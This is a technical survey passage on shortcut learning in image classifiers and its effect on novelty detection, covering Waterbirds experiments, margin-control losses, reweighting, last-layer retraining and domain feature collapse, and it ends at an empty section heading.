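Nagarajan and colleagues use the same argument informally to explain failures of deep networks. In one experiment, they gave most photographs of cats and dogs a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 20 points when all the test pictures were greenish. The researchers found that the label still correlated with part of the difference between two colour channels, which a person checking the dataset for shortcuts would probably have missed.

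### How much room for memorising is too much

Sagawa and colleagues studied overparameterisation, making a model larger than it needs to be to fit its training set. In their linear analysis, unlike in the worked example, the core feature is itself unreliable. A classifier that uses the core feature must memorise a fixed share of all the examples, while one that uses the shortcut must memorise only the exceptions. If exceptions are rare and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, using the shortcut requires less memorising and therefore smaller weights.

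They proved that with enough noise features, and at most one exception in about 2,000 examples, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of the worst group. With no noise features and extra weight on the exceptions, the worst-group error in a comparable setting is below a quarter.

Their blond-hair networks followed this pattern. When training gave extra weight to the rare groups, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, compared with more than 60% for the largest. Without the extra weight, networks of all sizes did badly on the worst group. In simulations, larger models did better on it when the groups were the same size or the shortcut was noisy enough, so overparameterisation is not harmful in itself.

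A classifier can rely on a shortcut even when it has fewer features than training examples. Puli and colleagues trained a linear classifier with 300 features on 1,000 examples. A core feature determined the label, and a shortcut ten times as large agreed with the label in 90% of examples. The classifier got every training example right, but only about 30% of new exceptions, where the shortcut disagreed with the label. They proved that this can happen if the shortcut is strong enough and the number of features is large compared with the number of exceptions in the training set. These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues if what matters is having enough capacity to memorise the exceptions, which takes far less than memorising the whole training set.

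This also explains why giving exceptions more weight in the loss may fail in a large model. The extra weight affects how quickly the margins grow, but each example still has to reach a margin of 1, and the smallest model weights that achieve this are the same. Removing ordinary examples does change the solution. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the celebrity photographs to make the four groups equal in size. A large network trained on these had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%.

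In the worked example, balancing the groups leaves ten ordinary examples and ten exceptions. The shortcut's contribution falls to zero, but the model can easily memorise so small a training set, and its accuracy on new inputs is only 65%. The celebrity photographs evidently had stronger core features, or enough examples left after balancing, to avoid such a large drop in accuracy.

### Reliance that remains because training stops

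Real training stops long before the maximum-margin limit, which gives shortcuts a further advantage. Nagarajan and colleagues study the case without noise, where the maximum-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight. If the shortcut has size $B$ and agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the examples, the first steps increase its weight in proportion to $(2p-1)B$. Later steps correct this only slowly, because the residuals are tiny by then. The shortcut's share of the score falls only like $1/\log t$ with training time $t$, and more slowly when $p$ is larger.

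To separate this effect from the preference for small weights, they made two copies of each training picture, one with a shortcut that agreed with the label and one with a shortcut that disagreed. They then built a second training set by repeating the agreeing copies until there were ten for every disagreeing one. Exact repetitions do not change the maximum-margin solution, yet a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the shortcut when trained on the second set.

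*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that training can also favour a shortcut in an XOR problem, where the core rule combines inputs in a way that no straight boundary can express.

### Changing the loss

If confident examples stop contributing, and ordinary training keeps increasing the margins, one remedy is to stop rewarding large margins. Pezeshki and colleagues add a penalty on the score, a method they call spectral decoupling:

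$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \frac{\lambda}{2} f(x)^2$$

For a suitable $\lambda$, the loss falls until the margin reaches a certain value and then rises. Puli and colleagues tested this loss and three others with the same property, which they call margin control. All four encourage the classifier to give every example the same margin. In their linear model, with fewer features than examples, Puli and colleagues proved that a classifier with equal margins must use only the core feature, because there are more examples than weights to adjust and only the core feature can give every example exactly the same margin.

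This proof does not cover the worked example, which has 1,026 weights and 100 training examples. The shortcut solution already gives every training example a margin of 1. Gradient descent from zero can only reach weights that are linear combinations of the training examples, and only one such combination, apart from its scale, gives them all equal margins. A margin-control loss that reaches equal margins would therefore produce the same classifier. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins do not determine the solution in an overparameterised model.

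Their deep networks improved even though they were also overparameterised. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the blond-hair task and for CivilComments, where a network classifies online comments as toxic or not and mentions of demographic groups act as the shortcut. "With groups" means the researchers used group labels to choose the training settings. Just Train Twice, an earlier method, trains a second network with more weight on the examples the first one got wrong.

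| Training | Hair, with groups | Hair, without | Comments, with groups | Comments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 60.7 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2 | 53.3 | 69.9 | 53.4 |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4 | 70.3 | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| Logarithmic penalty on the score | 82.8 | 74.2 | 68.4 | 66.8 |

The advantage is largest without group labels, which is the more realistic case because people often don't know the shortcut in advance. (Puli and colleagues also report gains on Waterbirds.) But the figures average only two runs, and ordinary training on the hair task had a standard deviation of 9.4 points. Its worst-group accuracy also changed by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The researchers suggest that large values of these settings act like margin control by keeping the margins from growing, and their loss curves are consistent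 with this.

Pezeshki and colleagues report a larger gain on the hair task, from 40.4% to 83.2%, using a version of the penalty with four settings to tune. Average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. On the coloured digits, spectral decoupling raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% when the relation between colour and label was reversed, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. They note that they tuned the method on the test conditions. The result therefore shows that the penalty can change what a network relies on, but not that one could find the right setting in practice.

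The new network still used colour. On coloured pictures without a digit, it gave the same kind of answers as the ordinary network, but with an entropy of 0.41 instead of zero. It had also learned the shapes of the digits, which could now outweigh the colour. Lower confidence when only the shortcut is present might help a novelty score, though Pezeshki and colleagues did not test this.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) argues that the preference for large margins cannot be the only important cause of shortcut learning. Networks trained with squared error, which penalises overly large margins, still relied on shortcuts, as the worked example would suggest. Arguing for generative classifiers, Li and colleagues blame both the fading gradient and the overfitted exceptions.

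## Novel objects on familiar backgrounds: the Waterbirds experiments

The linear example suggests that a classifier will often accept a novel input that comes with a familiar shortcut. Researchers can test this on pictures with Waterbirds, which places birds from CUB, a collection of bird photographs sorted by species, on land or water scenes from Places. Each picture is labeled by whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the bird and background match in 4,555 pictures of the standard training set and disagree in only 240, so the background alone predicts the label 95% of the time. Researchers can also generate new versions with a stronger or weaker correlation.

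### Novel pictures with and without a familiar background

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat a picture as the product of two sets of features:

$$x = \tau(z_\text{inv}, z_e)$$

The invariant features $z_\text{inv}$ depend on the label and correspond to core features, such as beak shape. The environmental features $z_e$ depend on the surroundings and can act as shortcuts. The function $\tau$ stands for whatever process turns both into pixels. A novel picture has none of the invariant features of the training classes, but its environment may be familiar (a boat on water) or unfamiliar (a cat indoors).

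The experiments used ResNet-18 networks pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on versions of Waterbirds in which a share $r$ of each kind of bird had the matching background. At $r = 0.5$, the background does not help to predict the label. The novel pictures with familiar backgrounds were land and water scenes from Places, which were novel mainly because they had no bird. Those with unfamiliar backgrounds came from three collections, one of house numbers and two of scenes. The table gives results for the energy score in percent, averaged over the three collections for unfamiliar backgrounds.

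| Share of matching backgrounds | FPR@95, familiar background | AUROC, familiar background | FPR@95, unfamiliar background | AUROC, unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 88.5 | 19.2 | 92.8 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 81.0 | 37.4 | 92.5 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 79.8 | 51.3 | 86.8 |

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse. For familiar backgrounds, though, the change happens between 50% and 70%, and the FPR@95 had a standard deviation of about 13 points over only four runs. The difference between the two kinds of novel picture is clearer and already large without any correlation, so a familiar background makes a novel picture hard to detect even if the network has no reason to use the background as a shortcut.

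Their experiment with coloured digits gives better evidence for the effect of the correlation. They trained networks from scratch to distinguish 0 from 1. Each digit had two background colours of its own, which appeared in 50%, 70% or 90% of its pictures. The novel pictures did contain new objects, the digits 5 to 9, on the familiar colours. As that percentage increased, the FPR@95 rose from 5% to 14% to 30%, while accuracy on 0 and 1 stayed above 99.9%. More classification errors therefore can't explain the decline in detection, though they could with the mislabelled training sets of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues.

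In a third experiment, the networks learned to recognise grey hair in photographs of celebrities. About 83% of the grey-haired people were men, and the same share of the people without grey hair were women. The FPR@95 was 71% when the novel inputs were bald men, compared with 14% for unrelated pictures. Lowering the correlation to 70% reduced the FPR@95 for bald men by only one percentage point.

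### Why a stronger correlation can make detection worse

If a network uses the background to choose a label, a picture that contains only the background should get the matching label. Ming and colleagues found that 94% of the novel water scenes and 81% of the land scenes did. They also report that the networks classified 87% of the bald men as grey-haired. This is weaker evidence for a shortcut based on gender, because bald men are often older and the networks may have responded to age.

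Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logits for a Waterbirds picture are roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the logits for the background alone, which helps to explain the confidence. A picture of an empty lake loses the bird's contribution but keeps the background's, much as the novel inputs in the linear example kept the shortcut's contribution. The missing bird matters less when the network relies more on the background.

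This cannot be the whole explanation, because detection of house numbers and unfamiliar scenes also got worse, and by more percentage points. The threshold may also contribute. A network that relies on the background will be less sure about a waterbird on land, but the threshold still has to accept 95% of familiar pictures. If 10% of familiar pictures have the wrong background, the threshold must accept at least half of the mismatched ones, along with any novel pictures that get similar scores.

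Ming and colleagues also prove that high confidence is possible without any core feature. In their model, $y$ is +1 or −1, the core features have mean $y\mu_\text{inv}$, and the environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, with different values in each training environment. Suppose the number of environments is no larger than the number of environmental features, and the environments' means are linearly independent. Then there is a direction $u$ for which

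$$\beta = \frac{u^\top \mu_e}{\sigma_e^2}$$

is the same positive number in every environment. A classifier can use this direction as a shortcut that works equally well in all of them, so a training method that only looks for stable rules has no reason to reject it. If the two classes are equally common, a novel input whose core features are irrelevant to the labels gets the probability

$$p(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\beta\, u^\top z_e}}$$

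For example, with $\beta = 1.5$ and $u^\top z_e = 1.5$, the probability is 0.989. A classifier that used only the core features would return 0.5. The theorem shows that such inputs exist at any level of confidence, but not how often they occur. In an ordinary familiar input, the core features also raise the confidence, so a detector may still partly separate familiar inputs from novel ones.

### Scores from the features

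The next table compares the FPR@95, in percent, of five scores from the same experiments. The results are for 70% matching backgrounds in Waterbirds and the strongest correlation in the other two tasks. ODIN is a variant of the softmax score that rescales the logits and slightly alters the picture before computing the confidence.

| Score | Waterbirds, unfamiliar background | Waterbirds, familiar background | New digits, familiar colour | Bald men |
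|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 47.5 | 74.7 | 43.0 | 83.7 |
| ODIN | 34.1 | 77.3 | 38.1 | 81.1 |
| Energy | 37.4 | 74.2 | 30.5 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.8 | 69.4 | 15.0 | 78.8 |
| GRAM | 0.7 | 58.3 | 4.3 | 81.2 |

The two feature-based scores detect almost every picture with an unfamiliar background. This is little evidence that they can recognise new objects, since a house number differs from a Waterbirds picture in almost every respect. When the background is familiar, the feature-based scores help a great deal on digits and somewhat on Waterbirds. They do worse than the energy score on bald men, at least by this measure.

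Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the comparison on similar tasks. They also found that novel inputs with familiar backgrounds were harder to detect, and that scores from the output got worse as the correlation grew, sometimes falling to chance or below. The Mahalanobis score was more stable, but on Waterbirds it could do worse than the output scores. They computed it from the last layer before the output, whereas Ming and colleagues combined all layers.

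Zhang and Ranganath think the features contain too much information about the background. A shared background makes a novel picture look familiar in many directions, and a distance score adds up the differences across all of them. For illustration, suppose a novel input lies three standard deviations from the familiar average on one feature and is typical on all others. A detector that uses only that feature, with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, misses about 15% of such novel inputs. Adding 99 independent features that carry no information about novelty raises the miss rate to about 84%, because ordinary variation in those features hides the difference.

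### Training that is meant to ignore the background

One obvious remedy is to train the network not to use the background. Ming and colleagues tried five methods from domain generalisation, which aims to train classifiers that work in new environments. Two look for a rule that does equally well in every training environment, and two others try to remove information about the environment from the features. The fifth, Group DRO, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

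None of the other training methods helped much. With 70% matching backgrounds, the energy score's AUROC was 81.0% after ordinary training and between 81.1% and 82.9% after the others. On the hair task, it was 82.0% after ordinary training and between 81.9% and 83.4% after the others. Group DRO was best in both cases, but its advantage was smaller than the variation between runs.

Zhang and Ranganath instead reweight the training examples so that the background no longer predicts the label. If $b$ is the background, each example gets the weight

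$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid b)}$$

Suppose the classes are equally common and 90 of 100 pictures have the matching background. Each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and each of the other ten gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. Both groups then have a total weight of 50. The method comes from *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021), which developed it for classification and tested it on pneumonia X-rays, treating the areas outside the lungs as the shortcut.

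On Waterbirds with 70% matching backgrounds, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC from 82.1% to 86.9%, with standard errors of about 1.6 points over four runs. It also improved the softmax score on all three of Zhang and Ranganath's tasks, which used Waterbirds, coloured digits and blond hair. Sagawa and colleagues showed that heavier weights can fail in a large network that fits every training example. Zhang and Ranganath keep the version of the network with the lowest reweighted loss on validation pictures, which may have the same effect as stopping training before the weights lose their influence.

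For scores that use the features, they add a penalty on the information that the features and the label together carry about the background:

$$I(b;\, f(x), y) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log \frac{p(b \mid f(x), y)}{p(b)}\right]$$

The average is over the reweighted data. A second network is trained to predict the background from $f(x)$ and $y$, and the main network is penalized more when those predictions are more accurate. Including the label stops the features from encoding the background separately within each class. Reweighting also matters here because the background and the bird are correlated in the original data, so removing everything that predicts the background would also remove information about the bird.

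This generally improved the Mahalanobis score, but not for coloured digits, where the digit only partly determined the label. The results for blond hair varied widely at the strongest correlation. The method takes a lot of computation because the second network needs more training after every step of the main one. The features also still contained some information about the background.

### Why the two papers disagree

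Zhang and Ranganath argue that the methods in the earlier paper failed because they did not break the link between background and label. In that experiment, each background was its own environment. The water pictures do not constrain what a network does on land, so a rule can work in both environments and still depend on the background. Methods that remove the background from the features run into the problem just described and remove information about the bird too.

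For Group DRO, the explanation depends on how the experimenters defined the groups. If each group is a combination of bird and background, "waterbirds on land" is its own group and the network has to improve on it. If groups are defined by background alone, each contains mostly matching birds, and using the background remains a good strategy. Ming and colleagues describe the groups as combinations, but they built on a public code library that, according to Zhang and Ranganath, allows only groups that contain every class, and so groups defined by background alone. It is therefore unclear which version Ming and colleagues ran.

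The papers' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and Ranganath compare their 86.9% with the published 82.9% for Group DRO, but the standard errors are large enough that the four-point difference could be due to chance. The figures also come from separate experiments, and they note that Waterbirds results depend on the random seed used to generate the images. A fair test would run both methods on the same versions of the dataset.

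Reweighting is meant to approximate uncorrelated data, so results on the uncorrelated version of Waterbirds roughly indicate how much it can help. Ming and colleagues had an AUROC of 88.5% on that version, close to the 86.9% that Zhang and Ranganath reached by reweighting correlated data. Reweighting may therefore recover most of the performance lost to the correlation. It does not solve the rest of the problem, since the FPR@95 on the uncorrelated version was still 60%.

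Reweighting also requires knowing the shortcut. Zhang and Ranganath relax this requirement slightly by using the outer border of each picture in place of a background label, though someone still has to suspect that the background is the shortcut. A separate network predicts the type of bird from the border alone, and its predictions supply $p(y \mid b)$. This worked about as well as the true background labels on Waterbirds, where the background fills the border.

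### Recovering the bird from the features

The reweighting experiments retrained the entire network. The grey-background test of Kirichenko and colleagues had suggested that this may be unnecessary for classification, because their network recognised the birds once the background was gone. They went on to change only the last layer:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Take held-out pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, and compute their features.
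3. Discard the last layer and fit a new linear classifier to these features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) stresses the need for balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that held-out examples worked much better than reused training examples. This makes sense if the network has memorised the exceptions in the training set, because the features of those exceptions then no longer show how the network would handle new ones.

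The table gives accuracies in percent before and after retraining the last layer. In MultiNLI, a network predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are the shortcut.

| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| Blond hair | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
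| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO, which trains the entire network with group labels, reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the blond hair task. The core features were therefore good enough to match these results once the last layer gave them more weight. In the follow-up, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov and colleagues likewise found that most of Group DRO's benefit comes from the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues also mention a later method that does without the balanced set by giving more weight to held-out examples with a high loss.

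Networks can make errors on Waterbirds even when they haven't learned a shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network only on birds against plain grey, so it could not learn that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey but 75.2% on the usual composite pictures, and the latter was about the same as for a network trained with the shortcut. An unfamiliar background can apparently interfere with recognition even if the background never predicted the label in training.

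### How much depends on earlier training

All the networks in the table were pretrained on large collections of pictures or text, so their results do not show that training on a dataset with a shortcut produces good core features.

Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half, much like the digit-vehicle pictures of Shah and colleagues. This digit was the shortcut, and the core feature in the bottom half was another digit, an item of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit always matched the label, the networks misclassified every picture in the worst group. A linear classifier fitted to the networks' features still recovered the second digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicle.

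When the digit matched the label in 99% of the pictures instead of all, the linear classifier recovered even the vehicles almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. So a few exceptions were enough for the networks to encode the core feature. Earlier training may matter a good deal when there are no exceptions and the core feature is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

In another experiment, retraining the last layer only partly reduced a network's reliance on texture. The network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, chose the shape in only 21% of pictures whose texture and shape indicated different classes. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%. Training the whole network on them raised it to 81% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

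### From recognising birds to noticing that there is none

Last-layer retraining shows that the features retain information about the bird, which a score computed from them could in principle use. But the retrained classifier learned from labels which directions separate waterbirds from landbirds. A Mahalanobis score has no labels to indicate the directions in which a new object will differ, so it weights directions only by how much familiar pictures vary along them. This may be why the score helped so little in detecting novel pictures with familiar backgrounds.

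The retraining experiments show that features separate two kinds of bird, but a detector has to separate birds from boats or from empty water. Both classes have feathers, just as cats and dogs both have fur in the earlier example, so detecting feathers does not directly help the network classify Waterbirds images. The network may still have learned to detect them from earlier training on ImageNet.

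Retraining the last layer could still help an output score. It should reduce the background's contribution to the logits, so a picture of an empty lake would get a lower maximum logit than a picture of a bird. Kirichenko and colleagues measured classification, not novelty detection, so this remains a prediction.

Some of the missing information may be in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky report in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes discard important properties before the last layer, and that retraining a classifier on selected features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy. This fits the results for GRAM, which uses several layers and performed best on Waterbirds and the coloured digits. Zhang and Ranganath left out detectors that use every layer because these usually need novel pictures for tuning, and someone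 deploying a detector may not know which kind of novel pictures to collect.

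## Medical and satellite classifiers that accept unrelated images

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers trained on one narrow kind of picture, such as microscope images of colon tissue, often accept house numbers, textures and everyday scenes as familiar. These pictures ought to be easy to detect as novel because they have nothing in common with the training set. In the Waterbirds experiments, by contrast, novel pictures were hardest to detect when they had a familiar background.

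In a single-domain training set, all the pictures come from the same kind of source and share a look that is unrelated to the class. The look of stained tissue would help to show that a house number is not a colon image, but it does not help to distinguish one type of tissue from another. Training therefore does not reward the classifier for detecting that look, just as it did not reward the cat-dog classifier for detecting fur. The shared look is not a shortcut like the Waterbirds backgrounds, because it does not help to predict the label.

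### The information-bottleneck argument

Yang and colleagues turn this into a theorem using information theory. The entropy $H(z)$ is the average number of bits needed to record $z$, and the mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $b$ reduces the uncertainty about $a$. They split the input $x$ into class features $x_y$, which determine the label $y$, and domain features $x_d$, which mark the kind of picture. They assume that the two are independent. The network's features $z$ are supposed to minimise the information-bottleneck loss

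$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

which rewards information about the label and penalises all information about the input. The proof, slightly condensed, goes as follows:

1. Consider only features that keep everything the input reveals about the label. The second term is then the same for all of them, so only $I(x;z)$ matters.
2. The network involves no randomness, so $I(x;z) = H(z)$. The best features are those with the lowest entropy.
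3. This entropy has two parts, $H(z) = I(x_y;z) + I(x_d;z \mid x_y)$. The second part is what $z$ records about the domain features beyond what the class features already determine.
4. The first part must be at least $H(y)$, because $z$ still has to determine the label. The second part can be zero, so at the minimum it is zero.
5. Since $x_d$ and $x_y$ are independent, it follows that $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

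For example, recording which of six equally common tissue types a picture shows takes $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits. Suppose half the pictures have a darker stain, regardless of the tissue type. Recording the stain as well would take 3.58 bits, which raises the loss by one bit without helping to predict the label.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumption of full compression is extreme. It means that $z$ contains exactly as much information as the label, so all training pictures of one class would have identical features. Ordinary cross-entropy has no term that penalises $H(z)$, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that large networks may compress less.

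The theorem also does not determine what the network does with a novel input, such as a picture of a house number. Mutual information is an average over a distribution of inputs, here the training data, and every training image comes from the same domain. The theorem therefore implies only that the features ignore variation among colon images, such as differences in stain.

Compression may leave features with only some of the information about whether an input comes from the training domain. Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately one quantity can be guessed from another, then sets a minimum error rate for any detector that uses those features. If half the inputs come from the training domain and the features carry half a bit of information about which ones do, the detector must misclassify at least 11% of inputs. But a detector can also make many errors because it uses the information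 badly, so a poor novelty score is not evidence that the information is missing.

### Eleven narrow training sets

The experiments used 11 datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, butterflies, playing cards, clothing, food, waste, plant leaves, rocks and yoga poses. For each dataset, Yang and colleagues withheld about a third of the classes and trained on the rest, repeating this with five random choices of classes. They then tested on images from the withheld classes, which came from the same domain, and on unrelated images from eight collections, including handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

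They trained three kinds of network. The first was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the second was a vision transformer that started from DINOv2, a model trained without labels on varied images. The third was a ResNet-50 trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart.

The table shows the first network's FPR@95, in percent. The averages leave out the rocks, which the researchers treat as an outlier. The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the most similar training pictures. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits. For comparison, the last row shows the result of applying the nearest-neighbour score to DINOv2 features without further training.

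| Score | Colon, unrelated pictures | Kidney, unrelated pictures | Average, unrelated pictures | Average, withheld classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 53.0 | 76.6 | 38.9 | 61.8 |
| ReAct | 61.2 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 71.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 13.2 | 31.6 | 25.8 | 64.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 12.5 | 3.8 | 16.2 | 59.9 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 79.7 |

The abstract gives the 53% for colon tissue as the result for handwritten digits. In the detailed results, however, the network accepted 38.2% of the digits, and 53.0% is the average over all eight unrelated collections. Among these collections, the softmax score missed only 3.3% of the chest X-rays but 96.1% of the textures.

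### Whether the information is gone

The network trained on kidney tissue does not seem to have lost all domain information. It accepted 76.6% of the unrelated pictures with the softmax score, but only 3.8% with the Mahalanobis score. Its features must therefore have contained enough information to separate nearly all the unrelated pictures from kidney tissue. The output evidently made little use of that information, much as the output of Kirichenko and colleagues' Waterbirds network underused the information about birds in its features.

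Yang and colleagues say that they did not measure $I(x_d;z)$ and that their results do not prove it is zero. They also argue that training on a single domain destroys the domain information, whatever the starting network. The DINOv2 network fine-tuned on colon tissue is a counterexample to the claim that all of this information is lost. Its Mahalanobis score missed only 0.3% of the unrelated pictures, and its softmax score missed 11.4%.

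The softmax score may also fail when the training set is varied. With this score, the colon network accepted 63.5% of house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 network of Lee and colleagues accepted 68%. Yang and colleagues count CIFAR-10 as a varied, multi-domain training set. The two networks differ in too many ways for a precise comparison. A better test would train the same network on narrow and varied sets of the same size, but all 11 datasets here are narrow.

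The paper warns, independently of the theorem, that a hospital relying on the softmax score could have a classifier that accepts many images that look nothing like tissue. Yang and colleagues argue that errors in a data pipeline can cause such mix-ups, for example when a mislabelled chest X-ray reaches a colon classifier. They point out that ReAct missed 41.0% of the X-rays, but the simpler softmax score would have caught most of them.

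### Filtering by domain first

The proposed remedy first uses a frozen DINOv2 model to compare each input with the training pictures. It rejects any input whose nearest-neighbour distance exceeds that of 99% of the training pictures. Inputs that pass this domain filter go to an ordinary novelty detector based on the trained classifier.

With a nearest-neighbour detector as the second stage, the filter lowered the average FPR@95 on unrelated pictures from 25.8% to 2.5%, but barely changed it on withheld classes (64.4% to 64.3%). With the Mahalanobis score as the second stage, the improvement on unrelated pictures was much smaller, from 16.2% to 11.8%. The reason is unclear, since the filter was meant to do the same job in both systems.

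Frozen DINOv2 features cannot replace the classifier's own because they are poor at detecting new classes within the domain. For butterflies, their AUROC was 99.9% on unrelated pictures but 53.0% on withheld species, barely better than chance, while the classifier's softmax score reached 86.3%. The DINOv2 features easily distinguished butterflies from unrelated pictures, but they did not separate the familiar species from the withheld ones well enough for a distance score.

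The filter works badly when the training pictures vary a lot. The rock collection includes a marble countertop, for instance, and such outliers raise the threshold. Even with the filter, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 52.5% of unrelated pictures. Rejecting 2% of the training pictures instead of 1% reduced this to 27.9%, but the detector then also rejected more genuine rocks.

DINOv2 also has the advantage of training on a huge variety of pictures, perhaps including some like those in the tests. Yang and colleagues added the chest X-rays to check this, since they consider both X-rays and colon tissue unfamiliar to DINOv2. DINOv2 still separated the two almost perfectly. The filter's success shows that a broadly trained model can recognise unrelated pictures, but it doesn't explain why the classifier failed to.

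### Neural collapse and the lost directions

In a follow-up, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, explain the failure through the geometry of the features. They build on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, list its four properties:

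- The features of each class gather tightly around the class mean.
- The class means lie at equal distances from their common centre and as far from one another as possible.
- The last layer's weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean, measured from the centre.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With two classes, the means are the ends of a line segment; with three, they form an equilateral triangle, and with four, a regular tetrahedron. $C$ class means span at most $C-1$ directions, because their deviations from the common centre sum to zero when the classes are equally common. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but if it collapses completely while learning six types of colon tissue, all the variation in those features across the training pictures lies in five directions.

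To measure how far this has gone, Yang and colleagues compute the share $\hat\lambda_i$ of the features' variance that lies along each principal direction. The effective rank is

$$r_\text{eff} = \exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big)$$

If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the effective rank is 5. For the colon network it was 5.2.

A linear model shows why training might remove the other directions. Let the input be $x = y\,a + s$, where $y$ is the label, $a$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to $y$. A matrix $A$ turns the input into features, $z = Ax$, and training penalises large weights. Responding to any direction perpendicular to $a$ makes the weights larger without helping to predict $y$, so the best $A$ ignores those directions. Shifting an input by $\delta$ perpendicular to $a$ then leaves the features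 unchanged, since $A\delta = 0$.

Unlike the information-bottleneck theorem, this argument covers inputs that differ from everything in the training set. However, it assumes a linear network that has reached the optimum on unlimited data and so cannot memorise training examples. A real network pretrained on ImageNet may keep many of its original responses.

### Familiar pictures collapse, novel ones may not

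The follow-up proves that, for deep networks, a nearest-neighbour score cannot separate familiar from novel inputs well if both kinds of input have only small components outside the class directions and are similarly placed along those directions. The softmax and energy scores fail under comparable conditions.

The condition on novel inputs matters most, because training makes the features of familiar pictures collapse but does not directly control the features of a novel picture, such as one of a house number. Yang and colleagues measured the part of the features that lies outside the class directions. In 38 of the 40 networks with ordinary training, this part was larger on average for novel pictures than for familiar ones, which suggests that much of the signal for detecting novel inputs survives.

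It also helps to explain why the Mahalanobis score does so much better than the softmax. The last layer gives the collapsed directions almost no weight, so a small deviation along them barely changes the logits. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions the most weight, because familiar pictures vary so little along them. Collapse can therefore make a small deviation easier for it to detect. (In practice, a constant added to very small variances to keep the calculation stable limits this effect.)

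If collapse were the main cause of the failure, networks that had collapsed less should be better detectors. The next table shows how the follow-up's ordinary ResNet-50 networks performed on unrelated pictures. Accuracy and FPR@95 are in percent, and some values differ slightly from those in the first paper.

| Training set | Classes | Effective rank | Accuracy | FPR@95, softmax | FPR@95, Mahalanobis |
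|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney tissue | 5 | 5.3 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 3.7 |
| Clothing | 7 | 6.2 | 98.4 | 19.7 | 6.3 |
| Colon tissue | 6 | 5.2 | 99.7 | 53.0 | 12.7 |
| Satellite images | 7 | 8.1 | 99.3 | 49.8 | 13.7 |
| Waste | 6 | 79.0 | 90.0 | 34.7 | 14.5 |
| Yoga poses | 4 | 4.5 | 84.8 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| Rocks | 5 | 307.9 | 66.5 | 71.3 | 46.5 |
| Food | 67 | 65.3 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 52.2 |

The rock network had by far the highest effective rank and was one of the worst detectors with either score. With the Mahalanobis score, the four best detectors had all collapsed severely. Except for kidney tissue, poor detection with this score is associated more with low accuracy than with collapse, which fits the finding of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues that more accurate networks tend to be better detectors. The comparison is not conclusive, because the eight datasets differ in size, subject and difficulty,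 but it offers little support for collapse as the main cause of poor detection.

### Teacher-guided training

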